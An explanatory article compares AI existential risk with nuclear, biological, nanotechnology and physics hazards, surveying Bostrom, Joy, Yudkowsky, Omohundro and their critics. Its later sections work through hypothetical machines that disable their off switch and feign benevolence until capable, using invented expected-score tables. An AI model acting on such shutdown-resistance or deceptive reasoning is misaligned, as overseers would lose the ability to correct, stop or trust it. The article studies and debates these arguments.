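# Arguments that artificial intelligence differs in kind from nuclear, biological and physics hazards

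## The 2002 ranking of hazards and the case for treating AI separately

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In the early 2000s a few writers listed such risks, with artificial intelligence (AI) as one entry alongside nuclear war, engineered disease, asteroid impacts and particle physics accidents. Some of them came to think that AI did not belong with the others. They argued that a bomb or a virus does its damage without aiming at anything, whereas a sufficiently capable machine could pursue a goal, work around barriers, and leave nobody able to correct the mistake. This argument led easily, perhaps too easily, to the claim that AI was the most dangerous item on the list.

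The definition of existential risk goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope can be personal, local (affecting a group) or global (affecting all of humanity), and intensity is either endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In Bostrom's view, a world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not qualify either, though it might be terminal for the cities under attack.

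Bostrom added probability as a third dimension, meaning the best estimate people can make with what they know at the time. He considered the first detonation of an atomic bomb to be the first man-made existential risk, because some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but as far as anyone could tell at the time, there was some chance that it would, and people have to act on risk in that sense. By the same reasoning, a list of existential risks can include AI before anyone has shown that a machine of the relevant power is possible.

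### Eleven sudden endings

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into what he called posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater capacities and longer lives. In a "shriek", people reach posthumanity but realise only a narrow range of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses the things people value.

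The bangs are the part of the paper that matters most for comparing hazards. He ranked them roughly by how probable he thought each was to cause extinction:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology: someone releases bacterium-sized machines that copy themselves and eat, poison or burn the biosphere.
2. Nuclear holocaust: an all-out war kills everyone directly, through its effects on the climate, or by way of a collapse of civilisation that the survivors do not outlast.
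3. Shutdown of a simulation: humanity turns out to live inside a computer simulation, and the simulation stops.
4. Badly programmed superintelligence: people give the first machine of far greater than human intellect a goal that leads it to kill them.
5. A genetically engineered biological agent: a tyrant, terrorist or lunatic makes a virus with long latency and high mortality, or researchers make one by mistake.
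6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology: the same replicators as in the first entry, but nobody meant to let them loose ("gray goo").
7. Something unforeseen.
8. Physics disasters: a particle accelerator sets off a collapse of the vacuum, say, or creates a small black hole that swallows the planet.
9. Naturally occurring disease.
10. Asteroid or comet impact.
11. Runaway global warming.

Bostrom offered the order tentatively, as "a basis for further discussion", and disclaimed any firm assertion. He gave no probability for any single entry, only his opinion that putting the total chance of existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided". The ranking therefore shows that he thought superintelligence a more likely cause of extinction than an engineered virus and a less likely one than nuclear war, but not by how much. Not all the dangers were new. In a note, Bostrom pointed to the philosopher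 John Leslie's book on human extinction and to the then-recent controversy over an article by the technologist Bill Joy in *Wired*.

The fourth-place ranking also leaves out some of the harm Bostrom thought AI could do. "Flawed superintelligence" appears again among the shrieks, where a badly programmed machine takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. The next entry is a repressive world government, which a small group might set up if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. In that case the owners are at fault, because the machine does exactly what they want. Bostrom did not combine these scenarios into a total for AI, so his paper ranks hazards only within each group and does not rank AI overall against nuclear weapons or disease.

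Bostrom drew other distinctions between hazards. He separated risks created by human activity from natural ones, and thought the former much greater over the next couple of centuries. He also set existential risks apart as a category. These, he wrote, "are a different kind of beast" from car accidents, earthquakes or the two world wars, because societies learned to handle those by trial and error and could not learn that way about existential risks. He included AI in this category, along with asteroids and hydrogen bombs. The new technology he contrasted in detail with nuclear weapons was nanotechnology, which he thought hard to regulate because it needs no rare isotopes or large, conspicuous factories.

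### What the entry on superintelligence contains

Bostrom's entry on superintelligence is about 90 words long and contains one sentence of argument, one example and a pointer to further reading. His entry on deliberate misuse of nanotechnology is more than 300 words long and covers the difficulty of defence and regulation, and two ways an arms race might become unstable.

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and persuasion. In the short entry, it causes extinction only if three conditions hold. People have to build it, they have to make a mistake in the goals they give it, and its intellectual advantage has to give it the power to act on those goals against human interests. He stated the third condition openly as an assumption. Later disputes have mostly been about whether the second and third conditions hold.

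In his example, the makers mistakenly raise a subgoal to the status of a supergoal, meaning that they give the machine as its final aim something worth having for the sake of other things. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem. Because more matter allows more computation, which helps to solve the problem, the machine turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. That person also wanted other things, including to stay alive, but the goal left them out. The machine pursues a goal that its makers did not intend, although no component has broken and it bears nobody any ill will. Such a machine was later called "misaligned", which became the standard term.

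Superintelligence is the only entry on Bostrom's 2002 list in which the thing people built would itself be an agent. An agent selects actions by their expected effect on a goal and changes them when circumstances change. A passive hazard, such as an asteroid or a leaking reactor, does not choose its behaviour to reach a goal. Many of the other entries also involve agents, including the governments that wage wars, the people who would make a doomsday virus, and whoever might be running the simulation, but the warhead and the virus are instruments. Bostrom described the superintelligence case without drawing any general lesson from it about how AI compares with bombs or microbes.

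### The contrasts made explicit

That lesson came from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft dated 31 August 2006. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto, wrote in the draft that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite. The finished text appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic, between a chapter on pandemics and one by the physicist Frank Wilczek on physics disasters. By then Yudkowsky could name one or two exceptions to the general lack of discussion, including a section on the risks of AI in a standard textbook, but he still found that the field did not see the problem as part of its work.

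Because the argument appeared among chapters on other dangers, it took the form of a comparison. A difference in kind here means a difference in how a hazard works that makes the usual methods of estimating or controlling it fail. Asteroids illustrate the usual methods. Bostrom cited an estimate that a body at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, and he thought that people who spotted one in time would have a good chance of deflecting it with a nuclear-armed rocket. A body 10 km across would be far worse, but it would differ only in size, because astronomers would look for it with the same telescopes and engineers would try to deflect it in the same way. The claim about AI was that people would have nothing comparable to the impact record for estimating the danger, or to the rocket for controlling it.

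The chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic makes that case through four claims, scattered over some forty pages:

- A powerful AI would steer events towards whatever target its construction gave it, and people could die because the target left them out.
- A machine cleverer than its makers might resist correction and find ways past outside defences, so the only protection worth relying on is a machine that does not want to do harm.
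- Nobody can consult an actuarial record of AI catastrophes, as with asteroid strikes, or a precisely confirmed model that rules them out, as with proposed physics disasters.
- If the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence can decide the future by itself, its makers have to get it right on the first try.

These claims do not all rest on the same premises. The lack of a record would make it hard to estimate the danger from any new and poorly understood technology, even one of modest power. The other three, as claims about extinction risk, assume a superintelligence or something close to it, which did not exist when the chapter appeared. They describe a hypothetical system based on general arguments about minds and goals. They could still be right, but that depends partly on what kind of system engineers eventually build.

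The chapter uses the phrase "different in kind" for a slightly different subject, a future that contains minds smarter than human ones. Yudkowsky took the phrase from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. He objected to forecasts that put AI on the same graph as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy, or in a scene with skyscrapers and flying cars. "Sufficiently tall skyscrapers do not potentially start doing their own engineering," he wrote. His point covers the good that intelligence can do as well as the harm, and in the same passage he said that AI might be a powerful solution to other existential risks.

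### A separate conclusion about rank

Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that the challenge of smarter-than-human intelligence is "probably the single most dangerous risk we face". He called AI one route to that challenge, and the one he expected humanity to take. The chapter's earlier claims concern how the hazard works, and they are not enough on their own to establish how it ranks against others.

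Every bang on the 2002 list is global and terminal, so on Bostrom's three dimensions the entries can differ only in probability. To move superintelligence from fourth place to first, an argument has to show that it is a likelier cause of extinction than nanotechnology, nuclear war or the end of a simulation. The arguments about goal pursuit and the defeat of containment could partly show this. If ordinary safeguards fail against an agent, disaster becomes more probable once somebody has built a dangerous one, but these arguments don't address how likely somebody is to build one, or how soon. The missing record is weaker support, because it makes the estimate of the danger more uncertain without necessarily raising it. Bostrom had said that existential risks in general allow no opportunity to learn from errors, so the argument that a single failure would be final raises AI's rank only if it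 applies more strongly to AI than to the other hazards.

How high a hazard ranks is a separate question from whether it differs in kind. Bostrom put nuclear war second, even though it is a familiar danger with well-understood weapons and decades of strategic study behind it. He put physics disasters eighth because the best theories at the time seemed to make them impossible. Yet one such disaster, a collapse of the vacuum, would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart, so no barrier could hold it and nobody would get another attempt.

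## Self-replication as an earlier dividing line between hazards

Two years before Bostrom's list appeared, Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, separated new hazards from old ones by whether they could copy themselves. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000) dealt with genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included superintelligent machines that might compete with people for resources. He thought these fields threatened humanity in a way that the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century had not, because their products might be able to replicate and because people would need little more than knowledge to build them. The makers of an atomic bomb also need uranium or plutonium and a large industrial plant.

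The point about knowledge concerns who can do the harm. Joy wrote in his essay that accidents and abuses would for the first time be "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups" (quoted in Markoff, 2000). He explained to Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* that genetics and nanotechnology were becoming branches of computing, and that as more of the work moved onto computers, the barrier to entry would fall and finally disappear. He worried less about film villains than about an ordinary business venture with a disastrous result that nobody had foreseen.

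The argument about self-replication is about how far harm can spread after someone starts it. Joy compared a flu virus, which uses each person it infects to make more virus, with a factory that makes a bomb for someone else to set off.

### What doubling does to an accident

A bomb can release only the energy in its own fuel. That energy, called its yield, limits the direct damage, so a hundred bombs do at most about a hundred times the direct damage of one. Fires and climate effects can add a great deal of damage, but an explosion does not produce more bombs.

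The harm a replicator does depends on how long it has been running. If somebody releases N₀ devices and each copies itself once every T hours, then after t hours there are N = N₀ × 2^(t/T) of them. Suppose, for illustration, that one device escapes, weighs a trillionth of a gram (about as much as a bacterium), and copies itself every hour.

| Hours since release | Number of devices | Total weight |
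|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 trillionth of a gram |
| 24 | 17 million | 17 millionths of a gram |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 grams |
| 60 | 1.2 billion billion | 1.2 tonnes |
| 80 | 1.2 trillion trillion | 1.2 million tonnes |
| 100 | 1.3 million trillion trillion | 1.3 trillion tonnes |

The last weight is roughly the dry weight of everything alive on Earth. Real devices would slow down long before that point for lack of material or energy within reach, and Joy told Walker that a replicator spreads only until it reaches "some sort of limit". But the early rows matter more for anyone trying to control the replicators, because nearly two days after the release there would be only a few grams or tens of grams of them to find.

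The size of the release also matters little. A thousand escaped devices would reach any given total only about ten hours sooner than one, because ten hourly doublings multiply a number by 1,024. For the same reason, a clean-up that destroyed 99.9% of the devices would set them back by only about ten hours. By contrast, a defence that stopped 99.9% of a country's incoming warheads would prevent nearly all the damage.

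Exponential growth alone doesn't separate replicators from bombs, however. In an atomic bomb, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others, so the number of splitting nuclei also grows exponentially. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid compared his fear to nuclear scientists' earlier worry about an unstoppable chain reaction. They pointed out that a reaction too far above the critical level destroys its fuel in a single explosion. A bomb's reaction stops because all its fuel is inside the casing, whereas the replicators in Bostrom's scenario could feed on dirt. The fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere was, in effect, a fear that the reaction could spread to fuel outside the casing.

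### Bostrom's use of the contrast

Bostrom, who thanked Joy for discussions in his 2002 paper, used both parts of the argument. He made the point about rare isotopes and large factories, and added that the harm from imperfect regulation depends on the hazard. A ban that some people break may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a small illegal trade does little damage. But he wrote that "even a single breach could be terminal" with destructive nanobots that copied themselves in the wild.

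Bostrom's example from biology was an accident in Australia, where researchers were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They modified the mousepox virus and created a strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The strain does not affect humans, but Bostrom reported a suspicion that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. He was also worried that the researchers had quickly published their work in the open literature, and he found it hard to see how open biotechnology programmes could contain any such information.

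Mousepox could copy itself before anyone modified it, so the case is weak evidence that replication is a new hazard. It is better evidence for Joy's other point, because people with harmless intentions found out how to make a replicator deadlier, and the result was then available to anybody who could read and use it. The deaths among vaccinated mice also suggest that a defence against the original virus may fail against the altered version.

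Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant limiting certain kinds of research under a verification regime like the one for biological weapons. A writer for The Register doubted, in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), that such a regime was practical. Much later, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann explained in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* why inspectors would struggle to detect the work. Nuclear weapons work involves large objects, some of them visible from satellites, but a biological attack might need only a small laboratory and a few people. Peterson and her colleagues thought that preventing such an attack would take monitoring comparable to that of a pervasive surveillance state, and that hostile nanotechnology would require much the same. This supports Joy's contrast with nuclear weapons, but the argument rests on the small scale of the work rather than on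 self-replication, so it would also apply to a poison that never copied itself.

### Whether replication is a fixed property

Brown and Duguid objected mainly that nothing replicates by itself. The seaweed taxifolia, for example, had escaped through aquarium outlet pipes and was spreading over the sea floor off France and California, but only because it had found a suitable place with no predators. They quoted the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, who said that artificial replicators work in "carefully controlled artificial environments" and are not robust enough to survive outside them. People could therefore control a replicator by controlling what it depends on, as they had controlled disease through hand washing and sanitary codes.

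Brown and Duguid also compared Joy's reasoning to that of Thomas Malthus, the economist who predicted that population would outgrow food. His rule implied a 256-fold rise in population by 2000, when the actual rise was about sixfold. The table above would mislead readers in the same way if they took it as a forecast. But Brown and Duguid's argument is stronger against nanobots, which nobody had built, than against germs, which already live in human bodies. They noted that a virus that is too efficient kills its host and so loses the means to reproduce. That limit is weaker for Bostrom's doomsday virus, which combined high mortality with long latency, because infected people would have time to pass it on before they died.

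Bostrom listed several ways to prevent a nanotechnology accident: engineers could avoid self-replication altogether, make the devices depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. He therefore considered accidental misuse a smaller concern than deliberate misuse.

Eric Drexler, the engineer who coined the term "grey goo" for runaway replicators, came to put more weight on the first option. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he explained that he and Chris Phoenix had published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not copy themselves. If so, a manufacturer would have no commercial reason to build self-replicating ones. He complained that the fear of grey goo had drawn attention away from serious questions, including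 strategic competition.

A post from the Foresight Institute, an organisation Drexler founded, took this further with a thought experiment about two molecular manufacturing machines that can produce the same range of goods. The first does more of the work but, unlike the second, cannot copy itself. Yet the first can build the second, and a government trying to acquire the technology would gain more from the first. The post concluded that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a test of the risk of accidents or abuse. That goes too far for accidents, because a machine that can copy itself in the wild could spread out of control in a way that other machines can't. The example is more convincing for deliberate abuse, where the risk depends on everything the owner can make.

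None of these precautions would stop somebody who wanted to build a destructive replicator. Bostrom compared nanotechnology to nuclear technology, which people could in principle have used only for peaceful reactors but which governments also used for weapons. He warned that nanotechnology could also be used for weapons, and that its military uses might carry unavoidable risks of serious accidents.

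People also disagreed about whether defense against replicators was practical. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas concluded that countermeasures should be feasible, though developing and deploying them would take significant effort. Joy replied in late 2000 that any such shield looked too dangerous to try deploying.

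### Where the test leaves AI

If self-replication separates the more dangerous hazards from the rest, then AI belongs with engineered germs and nanobots, so the test cannot show that AI differs from either. The test also groups old hazards with new ones. Joy claimed that no destructive technology had yet been able to copy itself, but a weapon made from a contagious germ does, and Brown and Duguid pointed out that biological warfare had long existed.

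AI easily meets the test of self-replication. Bostrom observed that machine intelligences could reproduce almost instantly if they had the resources, and Peterson and her colleagues expected that once somebody had built an AI better than humans at all intellectual tasks, knowledge of how to build others would spread rapidly. But Joy did not think copying alone made software dangerous. He called replication within a computer or a network a possible "nuisance", and kept his stronger warning for copying that could do substantial damage in the physical world. Copying also doesn't explain the danger in Bostrom's example of a machine that takes apart the solar system to solve a mathematical problem. That danger comes from the machine's goal, which it could pursue as one enormous computer without copying itself.

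Some people doubted that any such line was worth drawing. Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave from his post as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, most often by claiming that the next generation of it was "really different and really scary". That is a fair reason to ask for a mechanism. Joy offered one, self-replication, but it wasn't peculiar to AI.

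### Adaptation without foresight

Germs also adapt, which makes them look more like AI than a bomb does. When a virus copies itself, it sometimes makes errors. Many of these errors damage the new virus or make no difference, but a few happen to help it spread in its current surroundings. Viruses with those changes leave more copies and, after many generations, make up most of the population, a process called natural selection.

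A drug can therefore stop working without any individual virus adapting to it, because some variants happen to resist the drug and multiply while it suppresses the others. The virus has no representation of the drug, the doctor or its own future, so this resistance is not a deliberate countermove, though it may look like one to a doctor. Likewise, a virus with a long latent period does not stay latent because it is being watched.

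Selection also favours only what helps at the time. If a variant copied itself more slowly but could survive a vaccine due next year, its faster competitors would tend to crowd it out, and it might no longer exist when the vaccine arrived. A planner could accept a loss now for a later gain. Selection can still be powerful, because a large population that reproduces quickly can produce a vast number of variants, and some may defeat a defence that its designers thought was sound. But because selection can't plan ahead, people can sometimes prevent adaptation by preventing variation. If almost every mutation disabled a nanobot, as in Bostrom's last safeguard, selection would have very few working variants to act on.

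Brown and Duguid touched on this difference when they wrote that replicators might overrun humanity either "willfully", as intelligent robots, or "blindly", as organisms or nano devices. They dismissed the first possibility mainly on the basis of the robots of 2001, which could not learn, converse or show common sense. In the appendix to his paper, Bostrom wrote that a machine intelligence that could predict some aspects of its own evolution could modify itself straight away "rather than waiting to be outcompeted". A population of germs also changes when its circumstances change, but no germ chooses the change for its expected effect on a goal, so even a fast-adapting germ is a passive hazard.

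## Goal pursuit as the difference between AI and a passive hazard

The writers who set AI apart from other hazards thought that a capable machine would do something close to working out what threatens it, whereas a virus becomes resistant to a drug without doing so. In their argument, the machine has a goal that is not quite the one its makers meant to give it. Trying to stop or correct the machine makes it less likely to reach that goal, so it has a reason to get round the people who try. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others developed this argument in stages between 2001 and 2010.

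### A goal the makers did not mean

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, was already concerned with machines that make "real-world plans in pursuit of goals". He rejected the film plot in which machines come to resent their masters, and two of his section headings are "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait" and "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity". A machine without evolved instincts would have no resentment to act on, so the danger would have to come from its goals.

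A year before Bostrom, Yudkowsky told the same story of a machine that uses up the solar system to solve a mathematical problem, in his version the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He attributed the story to an imagined sceptic and replied that everyone who hears it uses their own complicated judgement to recognise that the machine has behaved badly. If engineers could build a machine that fully understood this judgement, they might avoid such behaviour altogether.

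In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) gave the best-known example of a mistaken goal, a superintelligence whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom thought a well-meaning team could produce such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goals. In a subtler version, the machine creates a world that people today might call desirable but that permanently lacks something essential to a good life.

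Bostrom argued that the paperclip machine would also resist any attempt to change its goal, because it would judge each option by the goal it has at the time. If its goal is X, and it expects that switching to Y would make X less likely, it would reject the switch. By the same reasoning, a friendly machine would not choose to become unfriendly. Bostrom took this as grounds for giving a superintelligence one explicit top goal. He conceded that the reasoning need not apply to people, who may not have a top goal.

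Yudkowsky (2006) warned in the draft of his chapter against inferring what an AI will do from what it could do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but the future won't necessarily be full of giant cheesecakes, because the machine might not have the goal of baking one. He applied this to his own side of the argument as well, noting that an AI able to wipe out humanity would not necessarily do so.

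He also divided the ways of getting a goal wrong into two overlapping groups. In a technical failure, the makers misunderstand their own code, so the machine does not work as they think it does. In a philosophical failure, the makers build what they intended, but their intention was wrong. Better testing might catch many technical failures, but it would not help with philosophical ones, because the makers would be testing for the wrong result.

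### Why the machine would resist

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the fullest early account of the last step in the argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version he gave at a conference in March 2008, uses the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. Because the robot can't play chess when it is switched off, letting people switch it off would work against its goal, so it will try to stop them.

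In the talk, Omohundro also expected the robot to copy itself to other machines and to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more of these would help with almost any goal. Goals pursued for this reason are called instrumental goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the tendency of different final goals to lead to the same instrumental ones "instrumental convergence". An article in Scientific American gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot has an incentive to disable its off switch because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off.

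Suppose a machine scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing, and there is a 30% chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.70. If it disables the switch, it is certain to finish but uses time and materials, which lowers its score by 0.05, so its expected score is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. A machine that picks the action with the higher expected score will therefore disable the switch, even though its score includes no points for survival.

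Disabling the switch is worthwhile only when the loss from doing so is smaller than the chance of a shutdown, so any loss above 0.30 reverses the decision. Designers could try to increase that loss by penalizing tampering, but the penalty would have to cover every method of tampering. Omohundro considered a similar remedy for a different problem, giving a machine a revulsion to changing its own code, and thought the machine might build other programs to do the work for it.

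A reactor leak does not choose between courses of action. Its operators may misread a gauge or arrive too late, but the leak will not speed up because they are on their way. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has drawn the same contrast between AI and nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. The difference affects how people can plan a defence. Engineers can work out where contaminated water will flow and build a wall there. Goal-directed behaviour is harder to block because its route is harder to predict. In Yudkowsky's example, a visitor to a strange city can't predict which turns a local friend will take to the airport, yet can be confident that the friend will get there. If one street is closed, the friend will take another, and an AI pursuing a goal could likewise find a way around a barrier.

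### Indifference and imitation

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues restated the case for the Singularity Institute in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". Drawing on Omohundro's point about resources, they argued that people need scarce resources to survive and that a superintelligence might use those resources for something else. If it harvested all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, people would probably die out even though it had nothing against them.

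They added that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it became powerful, because people who discovered its real goal could destroy it. To see why, suppose that in the invented example people destroy the machine if it tries and fails to disable the switch.

| Situation | Expected score if it leaves the switch alone | Expected score if it tries to disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt always works and costs 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
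| The attempt always works and costs 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| The attempt works 10% of the time and costs 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| The attempt works 90% of the time and costs 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

At a cost of 0.05, the machine does better to leave the switch alone until its chance of success passes 75%. Its goal stays the same, but its behaviour changes once it is capable enough. People who tested it before then would never see it touch the switch, and they might wrongly conclude that it never would. A reactor can also pass its inspections and fail later, but it does not behave better because inspectors are present.

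### Other hazards with agents behind them

Nuclear war and bioterrorism are harder to distinguish from AI than reactors are, because the people who start them pursue goals, hide their plans and look for gaps in defences. States may even make their own weapons more dangerous on purpose. Bostrom noted that a state can sometimes gain by making its technology or control systems risky, because it can then make a threat that partly depends on chance.

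The argument that AI differs from a passive hazard depends on the hazard itself being an agent. When a government owns warheads, other countries can try to deter or bargain with the government, and can separately count or destroy the warheads. If a machine pursues a goal of its own, the agent and the weapon are the same thing, and arresting the people who built it would not stop it.

Goal pursuit changes how a hazard works, but it isn't enough to make the hazard worse. A weak machine with a bad goal would be far less dangerous than a warhead. Human terrorists also pursue goals, but they are roughly as intelligent as the people trying to stop them, they need food and sleep, and most of them want somebody to survive. The argument about AI assumes a machine without these limits, one that is far more intelligent than people and has a goal that takes no account of them.

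### Whether a brilliant machine could make such a stupid mistake

Yudkowsky's draft imagined a superintelligence with a neural network that learned to recognise smiling human faces, and asked whether it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist whose work Yudkowsky had criticised, thought this argument contradicted itself. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he argued that the machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face, which even simple networks could learn to do.

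The two assumptions conflict only if a machine that learned the difference would also change its goal. Bostrom later argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. If this is right, the machine might learn that the pictures are not people and still make them, because it scores points for them.

Hibbard's objection still has some force, because it matters when the designers fix the scoring. If they fix it while the machine is crude, the machine will serve a crude standard however intelligent it becomes, but they may be able to correct the error before the machine is powerful if the scoring part keeps learning along with the rest. Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a machine learns from rewards, with one particular kind of network. A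 flaw in that network need not occur in every machine built within the framework.

In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* and co-edited the volume containing Omohundro's paper, rejected what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". This was the view that anyone who built an advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably cause the end of humanity. He complained that nobody had set out a rigorous argument for it. He argued that even if a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, engineers design minds rather than picking them at random, and they could raise and teach an AI among humans.

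Yudkowsky gave a partial answer in his chapter. He compared some AI researchers to alchemists, who expected their recipes to make gold without knowing why they should. Design narrows the range of likely minds only as far as the designers understand what they are building, and he feared that they might assemble a working intelligence from pieces without understanding the whole. This is a good reason not to assume that a machine will be friendly, but it doesn't show that a machine built by people is almost certain to be unfriendly. Goertzel was right that we can't derive a probability from the variety of possible minds.

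### Tools that only give advice

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed avoiding the problem by building AI as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. A more powerful tool could answer questions and suggest plans, and people would decide what to do. It would have no reason to disable its off switch because it would not be pursuing a goal.

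Bostrom had considered something similar in 2003. He thought that specialised superintelligences, limited to certain kinds of problems, might be feasible. He wrote that a general one "would be capable of independent initiative and of making its own plans", so it might be better to think of it as an autonomous agent. But Bostrom infers what a machine would do from what it could do, and Yudkowsky used his cheesecake example to warn against that inference. A program may be able to make and carry out its own plans even if nobody built it to do so.

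Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky that a route planner is safe partly because a short journey time is easy to define and the user can understand the route. A program looking for a cure for a disease or a plan for an economy would also need a way to rank plans, and people reading the top-ranked plan might not be able to tell what carrying it out would do. This argument is strongest for plans that nobody can check. It is weaker support for the claim that the program would resist a shutdown, the feature that set AI apart from passive hazards.

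The tool proposal also depends on developers wanting to build systems that only give advice. In the shutdown tests that researchers ran in 2025 and 2026, the models carried out tasks by running commands on a computer, so developers had already given systems the power to act.

Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018) raised a related objection to Omohundro's chess robot example in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, arguing that a chess program's goals have meaning only inside the space of moves it searches. Ordinary chess programs do not represent electricity or people, so they can't plan to protect their power supply. This is a fair criticism of applying Omohundro's argument to existing chess software. But he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to reach a goal by acting in the world, and his robot would need to know about off switches before it could resist being switched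 off.

### Whether advanced machines would have one consistent goal

The machine described so far always picks the action with the highest expected score. Omohundro gave a reason to expect machines to behave this way. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, spending time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards. A theorem in economics shows that an agent can avoid this kind of waste only by acting as if it were maximising a single measure of value, called a utility function. A machine able to redesign itself would have an incentive to remove its inconsistencies, if doing so did not take too many resources.

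Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, objected in 2022 that people use "goal-directed" to mean several different things. A useful system may tend to bring about certain results without consistently maximising anything, and customers who pay for useful behaviour will not necessarily push developers towards strict maximisers. She also doubted that the pressure towards consistency was strong enough, or its results predictable enough, to support the usual conclusion.

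The example of the three cities supports her point about predictability. The agent's preferences form a circle, which it can break by giving up any one of the three, and its favourite city then depends on which one it drops. Making the preferences consistent therefore does not determine what the agent will finally want. A consistent agent could also have harmless goals, since it could consistently put obedience first.

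The philosopher Thorstad made a similar point about instrumental convergence in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Even if staying switched on helps with most goals taken one at a time, a machine may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, which could count against staying on. An argument for existential risk also has to cover the particular case in which the machine's actions would lead to catastrophe, which would defeat a great many goals. Thorstad concluded that the argument needs a further premise, either that the machine gives no weight to human welfare and wishes or that something else often outweighs them.

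The stories about paperclips and the Riemann hypothesis already assume that the makers left human welfare out of the machine's goal. Thorstad showed that the argument depends mostly on this premise, which needs its own support. Instrumental convergence can explain why a machine with no concern for people would resist them, but not why anyone would end up with such a machine.

### Two theorems about shutdown

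Some researchers have tried to make the argument more exact. Thorstad examined a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether its shutdown button gets pressed. The agent can leave the button alone, act to make a press less likely, or press the button itself. Thornley assumed, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about the results of tampering but not about the tampering itself. He proved that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what would happen after a press. His assumption about tampering amounts to removing the tampering penalty from the invented example above.

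Thorstad replied that the theorem leaves out the effect of a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be harmful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine counts harm to people as well as its task, and that the request leads it to assign a 10% chance to a harm scored at −20. Obeying scores 0 and disabling the switch scores 1 − 0.05 − (0.10 × 20) = −1.05, so the machine obeys. If it gives no weight to the harm, disabling the switch scores 0.95, so it resists.

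The other theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, concerns a machine that has learned to do well in every situation it met in training and then faces a new one, where it can shut down or carry on. They assumed that the machine is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. Any set that makes shutdown the best choice can be changed into one that makes carrying on better, by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state that the machine can keep returning to. This holds if the machine cares enough about the distant future. The chance that the machine prefers shutdown is therefore at most a half, and that chance falls as the number of states the machine can return to increases.

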